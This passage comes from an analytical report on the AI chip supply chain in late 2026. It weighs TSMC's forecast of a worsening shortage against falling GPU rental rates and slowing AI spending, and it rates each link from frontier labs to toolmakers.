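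TSMC deserves some trust when it predicts that a shortage will get worse. It has reasons to stress scarcity, which supports its prices and reassures its shareholders, but it has repeatedly expected relief too early. In 2024 it hoped for relief in 2026. In October 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, it said it was working to narrow the gap in packaging in 2026, yet packaging was still holding customers back in July of that year.

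The prediction also depends on demand growing very quickly. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, then by 43% to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. If customers wanted 30% more chips in 2026 than they got, demand that year was 21.2 million, and 2027 shipments would exceed it by about 10%. For supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, demand would have to grow by more than 43%, to over 30 million chips. JPMorgan counts small and large chips alike, so these figures are only a rough guide to the number of wafers.

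Such growth is possible, as Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported that a senior TSMC executive repeated the company's view on November 23, saying that advanced capacity still fell short of demand. He spoke at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support economic confidence, so the remark adds little to what TSMC said in October.

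#### The evidence against it

The rental market weakened soon after TSMC's October forecast. Parekh wrote that an index of completed rentals from the data firm Ornn showed B300 rents down 24% since mid-October, and H200 and B200 rents down 16% and 9% since early November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". The B300's drop is the most worrying because the arrival of better chips can't easily explain the whole decline when the B300 is newer than the B200 and its rent fell the most.

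Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceXAI is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. The batch is less than 5% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has newer chips on the way, so the decision is weak evidence that it needs less compute.

Some of the extra supply may be temporary. New US rules that keep Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers could free those chips for other customers. The rules shift existing chips between customers, so the effect on rents should end once the freed chips are rented.

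A more troubling sign is that some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers they reserved but don't need, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. This is what one would expect after a period of inflated orders, and it suggests that part of the earlier demand was never real. But startups are small buyers compared with the frontier labs, and the brokers gave no total.

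The labs' ability to pay is a larger question. Since late August, B200 rents have risen by 48% while the price of Anthropic's tokens has fallen by 49%, according to Parekh. A rented B200 would now have to produce about 2.9 times as many paid tokens per hour to earn as much relative to its rent as before. Better software and more efficient models could provide some of that gain, but achieving all of it in three months would be exceptional.

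*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that lower token prices have increased the use of AI, but that spending on it has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending the most. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, so they leave out consumers and many large companies. If its customers are typical, demand for tokens could keep growing while the labs find it harder to pay for the chips that produce them.

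On balance, the shortage of new chips in December 2026 looks real. Rents are still far above the estimated cost of supply, foundry inventories are low, and some of the weakest prices are for older chips or smaller clusters. An even tighter market in 2027 is less certain than it was in October. But rents fell in 2024 too, before the worst of the shortage, so the recent decline alone is weak evidence that the shortage is easing. If B300 rents kept falling through spring 2027 while Nvidia's inventories rose faster than its sales, inflated orders would become the better explanation of the apparent shortage.

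### A verdict for each link

| Link | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab to cloud company | Working for 2027, partly failed for 2026 | Labs have signed long contracts, but Anthropic planned for low growth and then had to rent at high short-term prices |
| Cloud company to chip designer | Working | Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in a year |
| Chip designer to foundry | Working until about 2028, unproven afterwards | Designers have committed far more money, but little of it is known to cover later years |
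| Foundry to toolmakers and builders | Working now, but late | TSMC sharply raised its tool estimates only in 2026, about two years after the public warning |
| Toolmakers and memory makers to their own suppliers | Failing for 2027 and probably 2028 | Customers want more machines and memory than these companies plan to supply |
| Chip delivery to running cluster | Unknown | Companies don't publish the dates |

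Toolmakers are the weakest link in the chain because they can't supply all that their customers would now pay for. But much of the blame lies with those customers, since TSMC and the memory makers gave the toolmakers little warning in 2024, when orders were weak.

How one judges Anthropic depends on what one expects of it. It could have reserved more compute than its low-growth plan required, but it would have risked bills it couldn't pay. Its cloud suppliers or investors could have taken on some of that risk for a fee, and in 2026 Broadcom and others began to do so.

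A buyer judging a supplier's promise of compute for 2027 should mainly check whether the supplier has already assigned chips, memory and a powered building to that contract. For 2029, TSMC's 2027 budget and ASML's planned output are better guides than anything in the rental market.

### Private data that would settle most

The most useful missing records are the forecasts the designers first sent to TSMC, with the date of every revision. Suppose their forecasts from mid-2024 had totaled 250,000 N3 wafers a month for the second quarter of 2026, when TSMC could make at most 175,000. TSMC would then have received the information in time but discounted it too heavily. If the forecasts had totaled only 150,000, TSMC would have built more capacity than its customers asked for, and the mistake would be the designers' or the cloud companies'. The forecasts that the cloud companies sent the designers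 would show whose mistake it was.

The next thing to check is the cancellation terms, because a booking is stronger evidence of demand if it costs more to cancel. The terms would also show how much of its $390 billion in commitments Nvidia could get out of if demand fell.

Comparing TSMC's own estimate of demand for each node with the capacity it approved would show how much it limited capacity because it doubted forecasts and how much because it feared idle factories. Toolmakers' records of promised and actual delivery dates would show whether TSMC ordered too late or its suppliers delivered too late.

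At the other end of the chain, cloud companies know when each rack arrived and when it ran its first job. Even quarterly averages would show how many accelerators were waiting for power. These averages would be the easiest of these records to publish because they needn't reveal prices or customers' names, but a cloud company with many idle chips has little reason to be the first to publish them.
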